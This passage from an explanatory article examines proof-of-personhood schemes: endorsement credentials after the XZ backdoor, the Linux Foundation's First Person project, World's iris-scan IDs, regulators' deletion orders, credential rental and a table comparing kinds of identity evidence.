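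The system depends on issuers to enforce the limit of one per person and on endorsers to be honest. If Carol bribed her four colleagues, the proof would still be valid. Hiding the endorsers' identities also makes it harder to hold them responsible. After the XZ attack, a project would want to know who had vouched for Jia Tan. Public diagrams like the kernel's would quickly show this, but a proof that hides the endorsers would not, unless the system includes a way to reveal them.

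### First Person, the Linux Foundation's version

The Linux Foundation started work on such a system after the XZ attack. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked members for a way to show that developers are real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities. The work is called First Person, and Hart Montgomery, one of Choudhuri's co-authors, is a technical leader on it.

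LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes an early demonstration. Two contributors, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and sign relationship credentials for each other, which also state that each contributes to open-source software. When Alice later asks a project for contributor access, she presents a personhood credential from an issuer and the credential Bob signed, and the project checks both.

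Unlike the kernel's PGP keys, the full design gives each person an identifier that stays the same when the keys behind it change, so endorsements survive. It also lets a community such as the kernel project issue membership credentials, which members can show to other projects. LF Decentralized Trust counts these as personhood credentials only if the community gives each person just one.

The kernel project would therefore have to make sure that nobody joins twice, which vouching alone can't do reliably. It may rely on outside issuers for this. Affinidi, a company helping to build the system, says a contributor could get the first credential from an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation. If so, reputation would again depend on an issuer's identity check.

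About 200 people tried relationship credentials at a one-day meeting on AI and human agency in early 2026. They made more than 650 connections, about six or seven each. The trial showed that the software works and people will use it, but a credential exchanged after a five-minute conversation is no better evidence than a signature from a key-signing party. The Applied Social Media Lab, a Harvard group that helped to draft the specification, has built a prototype wallet that also lets an organisation sign as a witness to the exchange. This makes it harder to invent a meeting, but people can still misjudge the person they met.

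First Person would have made Jia Tan's work harder, since he seems never to have met Lasse Collin, but it might not have stopped him. If a state ran the operation, as the foundation thinks likely, it could have sent a personable programmer to meet Collin with a genuine passport in a false name.

### World's iris scans

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already issues certificates limited to one per person. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises, and software turns the images into a code and checks that no earlier user has a matching one. The person then gets a World ID. In April 2026 the company reported nearly 18 million verified people in 160 countries, but Proof of Talk, a conference organiser, notes that nobody has audited the figure.

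Irises are difficult to fake in front of a trusted device, and people can enrol without identity documents or friends to vouch for them. But enrolment shows only that somebody once stood in front of an Orb. World compares faces to check who is using the certificate today. The comparison can run on the user's phone, and *BioBind* (2026), a paper on a competing design, describes a draft version that runs on a cloud server. Both versions depend on telling a live face from a synthetic one.

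World also wants to connect verified people to their AI agents. In its 2026 white paper, quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World says that agents should be "recognized to act on a human's behalf" instead of blocked as bots. A shop could then offer one free trial per person, however many agents that person runs. Moltbook has about ninety agents per person, and the shop would count each person's agents as one customer. The shop could ban a dishonest customer but could not sue them, because it would not learn who they are.

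Regulators have objected to the way World collects and keeps biometric data. As Proof of Talk recounts:

- Bavaria's data protection authority ordered the company to delete every iris code it had stored, because it had no proper legal basis for processing them.
- Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data of more than 300,000 people. It had not made the required impact assessment, and had obtained consent by offering about 7,000 shillings in cryptocurrency.
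- Thailand ordered it to stop scanning and delete records affecting around 1.2 million people.
- Spain issued a formal warning in February 2026 when World planned to return, and the company postponed the relaunch.

World appealed the Bavarian order, and the case depends on whether an iris code that nobody can trace back to a person still counts as personal data. These orders also conflict with what the certificate is meant to prove, because World can recognise a returning person only by comparing irises with stored codes. People whose codes it has deleted could therefore enrol again.

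### Power, rent and exposure

An issuer that decides who counts as a person online has considerable power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in August 2026 that governments could press issuers to cut off somebody's access. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, compares the danger to the US Social Security number, which began in 1936 as a way to record payments and gradually became a general identifier. She recommends several kinds of issuer and proof, so that no single one can lock a person out. But by Porcelli's formula, each extra issuer also raises the number of identities a person can hold.

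Issuers can also fail to check that ID holders are human. DiResta reports that the founder of Humanity Protocol, another personhood network, admitted in leaked audio that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million IDs as human.

Even an honest issuer can't stop people from renting out their credentials. Idena, a blockchain network launched in 2019, required members to prove periodically that they were unique humans. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found that "puppeteers" soon controlled many of the accounts. Some puppeteers paid people to pass the tests and hand over their secret keys, which the tests could not detect because they checked only that a unique human was taking them.

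Renting a credential costs more than inventing a fake identity. Some Kenyans accepted about $54 for an iris scan. If people charged the same to rent out a credential, 10,000 identities would cost $540,000, whereas 10,000 accounts with British phone numbers cost about $1,000. Real rents could be much lower, since owners give up little by renting out a credential for an hour. Abusive partners and employers could also demand a credential for nothing. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) lists coercion among the flaws found across digital identity schemes.

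Relationship credentials also raise a privacy problem, because a record of who has met whom could expose a journalist's sources or a dissident's friends. Keeping the credentials on people's phones and showing only proofs is much safer than publishing them, as PGP did, but only if the software works as designed. Proof of Talk reports that in the rollout of an EU age-check app, the zero-knowledge features were switched on only in a closed demonstration version. A researcher also used a browser extension to get the app to accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly.

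### What each kind of evidence can answer

The table assumes a checker who deals with the other party only online.

| Evidence | Same party as before? | Human? | One per person? | Which named person? | Good conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans, selfies and voices | Weak, because AI can imitate them | Only if a liveness test works | Only if the checker compares each face with all others on file | Weak, because AI can imitate them | No |
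| Passkey | Yes, unless someone else has the device or has recovered the account | No | No | No | No |
| Signed state document | Yes, if a key on the chip or phone signs | Yes at issue, but someone else may be using it | Mostly, within one state | Yes, if the holder is the one presenting it | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at the same service | Yes at issue, but a program or tenant may be using it | Yes, for each issuer | No, by design | No, but a ban lasts |
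| Vouching | Yes, if the voucher knows the party and its key | Yes, if they have met in person | No | Yes, if the voucher knows the name | Partly, if the voucher has seen the party's conduct |
| Ratings | No, they need a key or account to attach to | No | No, and fake raters distort them | No | Yes, for past dealings, if the raters are real and separate people |
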